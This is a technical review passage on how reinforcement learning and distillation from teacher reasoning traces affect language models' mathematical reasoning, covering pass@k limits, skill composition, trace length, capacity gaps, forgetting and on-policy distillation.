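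The training in these experiments may have been too short. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the paper suggested that earlier runs covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration began. It found new reasoning patterns after longer training but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, pass@256 fell as training continued, but that run lasted 450 steps on mathematics alone, so it can't show what longer training on varied tasks would do.

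*Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled reinforcement learning up to a trillion parameters, found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. It interprets the early rise as the model discovering patterns that were "dormant during pretraining". On this account, early training widens the range of problems the model can solve in practice, and later training makes it more reliable within that range.

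*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of averages. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a growing number of others became unsolvable, offsetting more of the gain. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a one-in-256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time.

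Another result in the paper is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment restricted training updates to problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts, such as none, one, four or eight. Updates on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks, while updates on problems with more successes could lower it, with larger declines as the number of successes rose. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from problems with no successes until a later attempt succeeds.

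The losses fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found in three repeated runs that ordinary GRPO could lose solutions the base model reached only through repeated sampling. Its remedy is to find these problems using a stored set of the base model's attempts, then keep the trained model closer to the base model on them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also defines a problem's difficulty by how a particular model performs over many attempts, but uses that difficulty to choose what to train on.

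*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests why studies disagree. It found that models rely on features from the base model and therefore improve mostly on easy problems. Learning hard problems can widen the range they can solve but also make them forget easy ones. In a heavily trained subject, this forgetting hides the gain, while in other subjects models forget little and pass@k can rise. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that reinforcement learning changed their output probabilities without reshaping how they represent errors in arithmetic reasoning. This supports selection, although the evidence covers only arithmetic errors, a small part of reasoning.

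The evidence therefore fits only a weaker form of the thesis. Reinforcement learning can sometimes make an unsolved problem solvable, but most of the improvement in pass@1 comes from problems that the base model could already solve occasionally, and standard recipes do little to help with the others.

### Combining known skills

A model could also gain an ability by combining two skills it already has. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that required two skills together. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, but the gains didn't carry over reliably to the combined problems. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

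Puzzles with a simpler structure gave better results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, where a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and write trees of unfamiliar shapes. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and still struggled with trees that branched mainly to the right. If training had only made the model better at writing longer answers, the shape of a tree should have mattered less.

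*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. A 4B model trained on two-part problems solved 69.4% of three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. But models trained without joined problems already solved 40% to 70% of the three-part ones, so they could combine the steps, and much of the gain may come from doing so more reliably.

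*Select and Improve* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills when it has seen no examples of combining them. It fine-tuned models on the individual skills, with or without examples of two-part problems, and then applied reinforcement learning to problems with three to five parts. Models that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, while the others didn't improve, even though they had every skill they needed. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 result in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills without such examples.

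One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs some early successes to reward. A few two-part demonstrations could raise a model's success rate on longer problems from practically zero to a level that rewards can build on. A model that sometimes combines skills without demonstrations wouldn't need them. If so, reinforcement learning does more than select among finished solutions, because it can extend an ability well beyond the examples that started it, but it still needs some initial ability from elsewhere.

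### Knowledge and reasoning style in a teacher's traces

A teacher's trace can supply that start, but it contains both facts about mathematics and a style of working. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) examined which of the two raises pass@k. They first repeated the reinforcement learning test on smaller models. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 by 12 to 14 points, depending on which table in the paper is used, while pass@256 stayed at about 97%.

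Kim and colleagues then sorted the questions by how many of the base model's 256 attempts had succeeded. After reinforcement learning, 83% of the questions with 65 to 128 successes moved into a higher group, while three of the 18 questions with one to four successes fell to zero. They argue that training lowers success on difficult questions while raising it on easier ones, because the easier questions in a batch produce most of the successes and so determine the update.

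However, three questions are weak evidence of a sacrifice. If the 18 questions were spread evenly over one to four successes, two or three of them would fall to zero successes by chance, even without training.

For the main experiment, they compared the 1.5B base model with two distilled versions. DeepSeek had trained one of these on its 800,000 samples. They trained the other, which they call the reasoning-only model, using only questions that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model from Alibaba, answered these questions, and they fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct answers per question. They reasoned that since the base model could already solve these questions, the answers would teach it a style of reasoning but no new knowledge.

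The reasoning-only model improved from 60% to 68% on MATH-500, but the base model caught up with it when both were given many attempts, much as it does with models trained by reinforcement learning. The reasoning-only model's accuracy fell to zero on seven of the 18 hard questions, more than chance would explain. DeepSeek's model fell to zero on only two and improved at every level of difficulty. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's model reached a pass@256 of 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model, a difference of four problems out of 30. The base model didn't improve with 512 attempts.

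Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises this ceiling only when it introduces new knowledge. Their experiment shows that copying a strong model's answers to questions within the student's reach isn't enough to raise it. It doesn't show that new knowledge is what was missing, because the reasoning-only model also had a different teacher, easier questions and at most 30,000 traces. An experiment that kept the same teacher and number of traces and varied only the difficulty of the questions would be more informative.

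Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a large body of new knowledge isn't necessary, at least for a bigger student. Training on their 920 traces raised Qwen2.5-32B's pass@8 on the February 2025 HMMT competition from 10.0% to 65.0%, compared with 38.3% for the best of three models trained by reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues included problems that the student probably couldn't solve, which Kim and colleagues had removed, so the two studies may differ because of the difficulty of their questions. But eight attempts are too few to show the limit of what either model can solve.

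### Words, behaviours and what they carry

Hu and colleagues also found that on AIME 2024 their distilled model often used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 does. The base model and the DAPO-trained model almost never used these words and worked through numbered steps instead. Reinforcement learning changed how often some mathematical terms appeared, but it did little to increase the use of words that were rare in the base model's answers.

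To test whether the words matter, the team stopped the distilled model from producing 16 words and phrases, including "but", "however" and "another".

| Benchmark | Unrestricted | Words banned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 | 50.3 | −10.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 52.9 | 38.0 | −14.9 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 34.6 | 26.4 | −8.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0 | 56.0 | −4.0 |
| MATH-500 | 93.8 | 91.7 | −2.1 |

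The ban lowered the student's scores most on the competitions, but the student still did about as well as the DAPO-trained model on AIME 2024. In one published example, it switched to Chinese to express the same doubts and changes of approach. It had evidently learned to reconsider its work, not only to copy the English words for doing so. The Chinese wording probably came from Qwen's own pretraining, so even this imitated behaviour drew on pretraining as well as distillation.

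The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Words like "but" and "me" are common in all kinds of writing, so banning them could disrupt a model's reasoning even if they had no special role in it. Banning equally common neutral words would help show how much of the drop comes from this general disruption.

The team then had GPT-4o count how often the model tried a different approach in each answer and how often it questioned its own progress. The distilled model averaged 7.9 and 7.6 times per answer, respectively, on AIME 2024, far more than the models trained by reinforcement learning. With the words banned, the counts fell to 4.4 and 4.6. Models that showed more of these behaviours generally scored higher, but they also wrote longer answers, which leave more room for both. The counts are therefore stronger evidence that the student adopted its teacher's habits than that those habits caused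 the higher scores.

### How much was already in pretraining

Some of these habits exist before any post-training. *Cognitive Behaviors That Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) identifies four useful ones: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Hu and colleagues, who cite that paper, report that Qwen2.5-32B can show all four before and after reinforcement learning, and that researchers see this as one reason Qwen models respond well to training. In the problem about 900 residents, the 7B model before post-training first got a negative number of people, wrote that this was impossible and started again.

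The same may be true of DeepSeek's large model. R1-Zero was given no reasoning traces in post-training, yet its answers contain the reflective words that the 32B models trained by reinforcement learning lack. Hu and colleagues suggest that bigger base models may already use these words often enough for rewards to reinforce them. DeepSeek reports that the base model saw many reasoning traces in pretraining, which supports this possibility. The pretraining data also included answers from OpenAI's models, which could also have influenced R1-Zero.

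The clearest evidence that the abilities come from pretraining is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even with random rewards. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so the improvement must come from what the model already had. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't benefit similarly, so results from Qwen models alone can exaggerate how much reinforcement learning merely brings out existing abilities. But Yue and colleagues found the crossing curves for Llama-3.1-8B too, so those aren't only a Qwen effect.

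However, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning succeeded on Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates the first reasoning models. This suggests that the base model doesn't need to have seen traces from such models, although ordinary mathematical text may provide enough examples of checking and correction.

### Four possible origins

In distillation, the teacher's traces reflect both its pretraining and its own reinforcement learning, so the student's gains could come from either. Kim and colleagues separated the two in a small experiment. They fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on its own correct answers, and its score on new questions rose by only 0.8 points. When they instead fine-tuned the base model on answers from a copy that had gone through reinforcement learning, the score rose by 11.6 points, almost to the level of that copy. Both sets of answers came from models with the same pretraining, so the extra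 gain came from what reinforcement learning had changed.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the better answers were absent from the base model's output. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the base model could write such answers too rarely for them to appear in a sample of eight correct answers per question. But the result does show that reinforcement learning can produce something useful that another model can learn from text alone.

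| Possible origin of an ability | Evidence for it | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Student's pretraining | In Yue and colleagues' tests, base models overtook their trained versions at high k. Random rewards also improved a Qwen model. | Wen and colleagues found that many correct answers at high k came from flawed reasoning. Random rewards did little for Llama. |
| Teacher's pretraining | In Kim and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's 1.5B student solved AIME 2025 problems that its base model missed in 512 attempts. | The gain could also come from the teacher's reinforcement learning, harder questions or more traces. |
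| Teacher's reinforcement learning | Kim and colleagues' student gained 11.6 points from a trained copy's answers and 0.8 from its own. | The teacher was the same size as the student, and the tests covered only mathematics. |
| Student's own reinforcement learning | *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found that unsolved problems became solvable. In *Select and Improve*, models went from two-part problems to longer ones. | Other problems became unsolvable in the same runs, and the longer problems required demonstrations first. |

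## What a small student fails to learn from a strong teacher

Kim and colleagues' 1.5B student nearly matched its teacher, but that teacher was a copy of the student that had been trained with reinforcement learning. A student often falls well short of a teacher that is much larger or writes much longer traces. Imitating such a teacher can also make the student worse at tasks that the traces don't cover.

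### Long traces and large teachers

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained ten Qwen and Llama students, which had already gone through ordinary post-training, on answers to the same 7,500 questions from the MATH collection. One comparison was between long, reflective traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other was between answers from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, ranging from grade-school problems to AIME.

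| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
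| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student of 3B or smaller did better with short traces, and every larger student did better with long ones. The size of the teacher mattered less. Only the three smallest students learned more from the 3B teacher than from the 72B one, by at most 3.5 points. Each model answered each question once, so a single AIME problem moves the five-test average by about 0.7 points. Differences of less than a point mean little, but the 1.5B student's 7-point loss and the 32B student's 14-point gain from long traces are too large to dismiss.

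After training on the 72B model's answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7 points below Llama-3.2-3B, which is less than half its size. In Javaheri and colleagues' comparison, the base version of the same 8B model lost by 28 points with distillation. Both experiments used Qwen teachers, so this model may learn unusually badly from Qwen's text, though neither shows why.

The comparison of long and short traces also used different teachers for the two kinds. Boizard and colleagues had one 235-billion-parameter model write both kinds of answer, and their results for small students are less discouraging. With 1.3 million training questions on general subjects, traces raised the 1.5B student's score on open-ended mathematics from 24.1 to 43.7, and even the 0.5B student gained 4.7 points. With 300,000 mathematical questions, the 1.5B student gained only 3.2 points and the 0.5B student lost 5.3.

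The evidence suggests that a small student can learn from long traces but needs either more of them or a better grounding in the subject. DeepSeek's 1.5B student also did well on long traces, but it had about 800,000 samples and a base model with extra mathematical pretraining. Li and colleagues found that long traces were much less of a disadvantage for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics than for a general model of the same size. They suspect that small students lack the subject knowledge to follow a strong teacher's reasoning.

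Without these, the student may pick up the teacher's style before its reasoning. In Li and colleagues' students, the tokens whose rank changed most were words such as "wait", "but" and "let". In Boizard and colleagues' students, traces with wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as traces with correct ones. The smaller models often restated the problem or followed dead ends.

To address this, Li and colleagues mix one part long traces with four parts short ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 with this mixture, compared with 43.4 on short traces alone. Solving three more AMC competition problems accounts for 1.5 of those 2.5 points. Mixing answers from the 72B and 3B teachers in the same ratio gave 45.8, about 6 points more than either teacher alone. This ratio scored best of those the team tried on the same tests, which somewhat inflates the mixtures' scores, but Llama-3.2-3B also improved by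 about 2 points with each mixture.

### When a larger student with short answers is the better purchase

A trace that helps a student may still be a poor use of the budget. The table gives Boizard and colleagues' scores on two of their four kinds of test after training on the general questions.

| Student | Open-ended mathematics, short answers | Open-ended mathematics, traces | General multiple choice, short answers | General multiple choice, traces |
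|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

On open-ended mathematics, a 3B student trained on traces beats a 14B student trained on short answers by 1.8 points. But its answers are about seven times as long, and the compute needed per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so the 3B student uses about 50% more compute per answer (7 × 3 = 21, against 14). It also needs much less memory, which may make it the better choice on a phone or a single graphics card.

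The case for a larger student is clearer on multiple-choice questions, where students trained on traces write 10 to 15 times as much for smaller gains. Developers who work with such questions, have a student below 7B or need fast replies will usually do better to train a larger model on short answers.

Training on traces works best on open-ended questions with students of 7B and above, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it uses training compute efficiently even there. According to one passage, no student trained on traces matched a short-answer student with the same training compute at any size tested. According to a later passage, trace-trained students of 7B and above are among the most efficient in both training and use. In both accounts, the disadvantage of traces shrinks as the student grows.

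A developer can also use fewer traces. Training on short answers first and then on traces for the last quarter of the examples gave most of the improvement on open-ended mathematics. When Boizard and colleagues shuffled short answers with 25% to 50% traces, students improved at mathematics while keeping their answers short. Similarly, Li and colleagues' best mixture contained 20% long traces.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

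Trace length isn't the only reason a strong teacher can be hard to imitate. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied distillation in pretraining, not on reasoning traces. The students learned to match a teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token of ordinary web text, and were evaluated by their cross-entropy loss on that kind of text. Teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters.

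Let $L_T$ be the teacher's loss, $N$ the student's number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens it trains on. Let $\tilde{L}_S$ be the loss that the student would reach through ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. The team found that the distilled student's loss follows

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{g},$$

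where the remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. Predictions from the formula were typically within about 1% of the measured loss.

The student's loss is thus the teacher's loss plus a gap. The last bracket makes the gap smaller for students with more parameters or more data. The two factors before it make the gap larger as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to match. If the teacher's loss falls by 0.10 and the gap grows by 0.04, the student's loss still falls by 0.06, but if the gap grows by 0.13, the student's loss rises by 0.03. A larger student has a smaller gap to begin with, so it can benefit from a better teacher before it reaches the point where further improvement in the teacher makes it worse.

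Researchers call this the capacity gap, and earlier work described it in terms of model size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size, and tested this on students made by pruning their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the loss the teacher reaches. A small teacher trained for a very long time can therefore be as hard to imitate as a large one.

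The formula also implies that distillation gives a better student than ordinary pretraining only up to a certain amount of data or compute, which is higher for larger students. If the budget also has to cover training a teacher for a single student, ordinary pretraining always does better. Whether to count the teacher's training matters in DeepSeek's experiment too, but the formula doesn't apply there because the experiment compares distillation with reinforcement learning, not with training on more text, and the goal is correct answers, not low loss.

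It is also unclear how far the capacity gap carries over to traces, which don't include the teacher's probabilities. Javaheri and colleagues' 7B student did worse with stronger teachers, as the capacity gap would suggest, but a tight limit on answer length may have caused that. Li and colleagues' comparison of the 72B and 3B teachers is more informative, because neither teacher was built to write long reflective traces. In that comparison, the stronger teacher hurt only students of 1.5B or less, and only slightly.

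### Card games and compass directions

What a student learns by imitation may also not carry over to new problems, and imitation may damage skills the student already had. The usual slogan for this is the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.

"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images. Both methods started from the same model and used equal compute. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and was then tested on using "left" and "right". Other tests kept the rules but changed the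 pictures, from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities.

| Change in the test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new rule | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Navigation in text, new rule | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Card game with images, new rule | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation with images, new rule | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card game with images, new card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
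| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The answers used for fine-tuning were ideal responses supplied with the tasks, not the output of a stronger language model. In the card game, they listed the cards, their values and a formula, with no reasoning in between. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about distillation. A student that has always seen a king paired with 10, with no reason given, has learned little it can apply to a game where a king is 13. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% also seems to come more from the model still answering "north" when the new rule calls for "left" than from a lost sense of direction.

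Chu and colleagues blame fine-tuning itself, because the student still failed when they added imperfect attempts and corrections to its data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data is suitable, and attributes the failures to narrow datasets rather than the loss. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images, also attributes the difference to data and proposes filtering the training examples.

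### Mathematical traces and everyday tasks

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* is a closer test of distillation, because a larger model did write the traces. Qwen3-32B answered mathematical questions with its reasoning mode on or off, and Qwen3-14B-Base learned from the correct answers. Another copy of the student learned from the same questions, about 47,000 in all, through GRPO. The averages below come from the paper's individual scores. (For reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, the paper prints an average of 60.0, but the four scores it lists give 51.0.)

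| Tests | Base model | Distilled on traces | Distilled on short answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Tasks without much reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning also beat distillation on mathematics, even though the teacher was trained to reason and was more than twice the student's size. This is weak evidence that the teacher's strength is not the only predictor of which method wins, because the lead on AIME 2024 was only 3.7 points, or about one problem.

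The distilled student did worse on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. According to the paper, this is because fine-tuning shifts the model's internal representations and word choice further than reinforcement learning does. When the models wrote a resignation email, for example, 158 tokens changed rank in the student distilled on traces, including many instances of "wait" and "alternatively", compared with only 14 after reinforcement learning.

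The representations don't support this explanation as well as the words do. On tasks that involve little reasoning, representations shifted by an average of 38.2 in the student distilled on traces and 36.9 in the model trained with reinforcement learning, yet the two models' scores differed by 32 points. The student distilled on short answers shifted about three times as far, by 113.7, and still scored higher than the one distilled on traces.

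Some of the loss may be due to format. The student distilled on traces scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up statements and normally asks for a yes or no. Guessing would score about 50%, so the student probably often failed to answer in the expected form, whatever it knew. This is still a fault for a user who needs a short reply, but it should be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

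### How far the student has to move

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting under either method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. Stronger models wrote the fine-tuning answers for mathematics (DeepSeek's R1) and chemistry (OpenAI's GPT-4o), so those two results bear directly on distillation. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared forgetting at equal success on the new task.

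Scores on older skills such as programming and general knowledge hardly changed after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply in the mathematics task, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the older skills. In the chemistry task, the 7B and 14B students faced the same trade-off as the 3B student. The team also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, to check that the loss wasn't only a matter of format. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after fine-tuning.

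Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured only on questions from the new task. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with handwritten digits and 71% in the language models.

The digit experiment shows why the two methods move a model by different amounts. A network was shown a digit and counted as correct if it answered with any digit of the same parity. Suppose that when shown a 4, it answers "4" 50% of the time, "0" 10% of the time and an odd digit 40% of the time. It can become perfectly accurate by dropping the odd answers and keeping the others in proportion, which gives "4" 83% of the time and "0" 17%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is $\log_2(1/0.6)$, or 0.74 bits. If a supervisor labels every even digit "0", the network must move by $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or 3.3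 bits, to become just as accurate.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly rewarding a model's own correct answers leads to the first solution. A teacher's traces resemble the supervisor's labels. A student that learned to write one particular trace every time would move by all the bits in that trace, most of which concern the teacher's choice of solution and wording. Real students never settle on a single trace, so they move less than this, but the extreme case explains why another model's text moves a student further than the student's own text does.

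Other results suggest that what the student trains on matters more than the training method. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the digit network on the labels that required the least movement, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned it on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning, it forgot roughly as much as that network had. In the chemistry task, training only on the student's own correct answers preserved old skills roughly as well as GRPO did, so GRPO's use of failed attempts wasn't what protected them. The skills at risk include any learned in earlier post-training, such as refusing harmful requests.

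### Better data for the same loss

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons mixed up differences in optimisation, data and model ability. It also points out that many measured whether a model kept its old abilities, not whether it gained new ones. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) responds most directly to the question of data by varying the source and number of traces for Qwen2.5-7B.

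One experiment trained a student on the mathematical questions from DAPO and tested it on mathematics and twelve other tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those twelve from 33.8 to 43.8. The fine-tuning sets instead contained one correct trace per question, either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the copy of the student trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on either set raised mathematical scores about as much as reinforcement learning did. On the other tasks, both sets led to lower scores than reinforcement learning, but the traces from the student's copy worked better than those from Qwen3-14B. A blend with 30% of its traces from Qwen3-14B worked better than either set.

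Hou and colleagues then corrected an imbalance common to most comparisons. Reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each question, while the fine-tuned student had seen one. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct traces, as many as had appeared during reinforcement learning, nearly matched reinforcement learning on the other tasks. Adding about 98,000 wrong attempts made the two methods perform equally well, perhaps because a wrong attempt still contains many sound steps. At that scale, fine-tuning on a blend with 10% of its text from Qwen3-14B outperformed reinforcement learning.

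They explain this by the variety of the solutions. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, most of them rare, and larger sets included more of the rare ones. Students trained on larger sets also used these methods more often on the other tasks and solved more questions with them.

The scores on the twelve tasks again depend partly on format. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2% and the student of Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, both below what guessing would give. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. This test contributes 3.7 points to the gap between the student's average and the reinforcement-learning model's, and probably little of that reflects knowledge. Hu and colleagues' distilled 32B model reached 75.1% on the same test, so imitating a strong reasoner doesn't always cause this failure.

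Forgetting and poor transfer therefore come mostly from the choice of data, since the same loss gives good results on different text. But Hou and colleagues' best blend took 90% of its text from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so a developer who wanted to avoid reinforcement learning couldn't have made it. The student's own correct answers need no such model, but Kim and colleagues' student gained only 0.8 points from them. Text close to the student's own avoids these problems partly because it contains little that is new to the student.

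Training a small student on any set of traces from a much stronger model has two problems. Copying the teacher's wording changes the student more than learning the teacher's methods would require. And a student too small to reproduce the teacher has to leave something out, but nothing in the loss makes it keep the steps that lead to correct answers. A developer can reduce both problems by choosing shorter traces, a closer teacher or a mixture, but each choice gives up some of what the strong teacher could offer.

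## Combining a teacher with the student's own attempts

Distillation and reinforcement learning differ in who writes the text that the student trains on and in what grades that text. These two choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | The teacher gives a target for every token | A checker scores the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher writes the text | Distillation | Filtering of the teacher's traces |
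| The student writes the text | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning |

Developers mostly use filtering to prepare a distillation set, and rarely as a method of its own. On-policy distillation is an alternative to both ordinary distillation and reinforcement learning. Like reinforcement learning, it keeps the student close to its own way of writing, but the teacher also grades every token. Developers can also use the methods in sequence, most often distilling first and then applying reinforcement learning.

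### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Within months, NVIDIA tested DeepSeek's expectation that reinforcement learning would improve its distilled models. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B and 14B models with GRPO on about 49,000 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
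| The same after reinforcement learning | 69.0 | 53.6 | 44.4 |
| Distilled 14B | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 78.6 | 67.4 | 58.9 |

On AIME 2024, the final 14B model scored higher than both DeepSeek's distilled 32B model (72.6%) and Dev2 (74.0%), the model that generated its traces. The starting scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench are identical to DeepSeek's, so NVIDIA may have copied them instead of repeating the tests. Laboratories sometimes get different results for the same model. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's account of its Qwen3 models, lists the distilled 14B model at 44.5% on AIME 2025, not 50.2%. Even so, gains of 9 to 17 points on AIME are too large to come from such differences.

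The programming scores rose even though this stage of training contained no programming questions. Chen and colleagues contrast this with a 14B model that scored 19.3% on LiveCodeBench after another team fine-tuned it only on mathematical traces. That comparison overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek's students had already trained on programming traces.

Chen and colleagues also used a strong model, R1, to help choose the questions. They had R1 attempt each question up to eight times, kept only those for which its most common answer was correct, and discarded any it could answer in fewer than 2,000 tokens. During training they raised the limit on answer length in stages, from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000, and in the later stages dropped problems that the student solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts. They updated the student only once per batch of attempts. With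 two or four updates, the student's answers lost their variety after about 100 steps.

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base of DeepSeek's 7B student, on seven sets of R1's answers, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million samples. New questions helped more than extra answers to the same questions, and scores kept rising through five passes over the data. The team then applied reinforcement learning to several of these models. The models that scored higher beforehand still scored higher afterward, but the gap narrowed considerably. Traces and rewards are therefore partial substitutes, and each extra trace adds less when a long reinforcement learning run will follow.

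The result depends on the sampling temperature. If it is too low, the attempts are too similar for GRPO to compare, and if it is too high, too many fail. Liu and colleagues recommend a temperature at which the entropy of the model's next-token choices is about 0.3.

Researchers disagree about whether more distillation gives a better start. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025), also from NVIDIA, applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. It cites evidence that fine-tuning lowers entropy, leaving fewer alternatives to explore, but also evidence of gains from reinforcement learning after heavy fine-tuning. Alibaba fine-tuned its large Qwen3 models on a small set of traces for a small number of steps, so as not to limit what reinforcement learning could add. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 questions then raised the 235-billion-parameter model from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024 in 170 steps.

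Model size may explain the disagreement. A large model already solves enough problems to need only a few traces before reinforcement learning, while a 7B model has more to learn before it earns rewards often. But Alibaba took even those few traces from QwQ-32B, so its 235-billion-parameter model learned from a smaller model's text before becoming a teacher itself. For smaller models, distillation followed by reinforcement learning generally scored highest in both Mistral's experiment and Javaheri and colleagues'.

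### How on-policy distillation works

Each round of on-policy distillation has four steps.

1. The student receives a question and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher processes the question and the attempt, and returns the probabilities it would have given to the possible tokens at each position. It writes nothing itself.
3. The training program compares these with the student's probabilities at the same positions.
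4. It makes tokens that the teacher rates higher more probable and tokens that the teacher rates lower less probable. The changed student then writes the next attempts.

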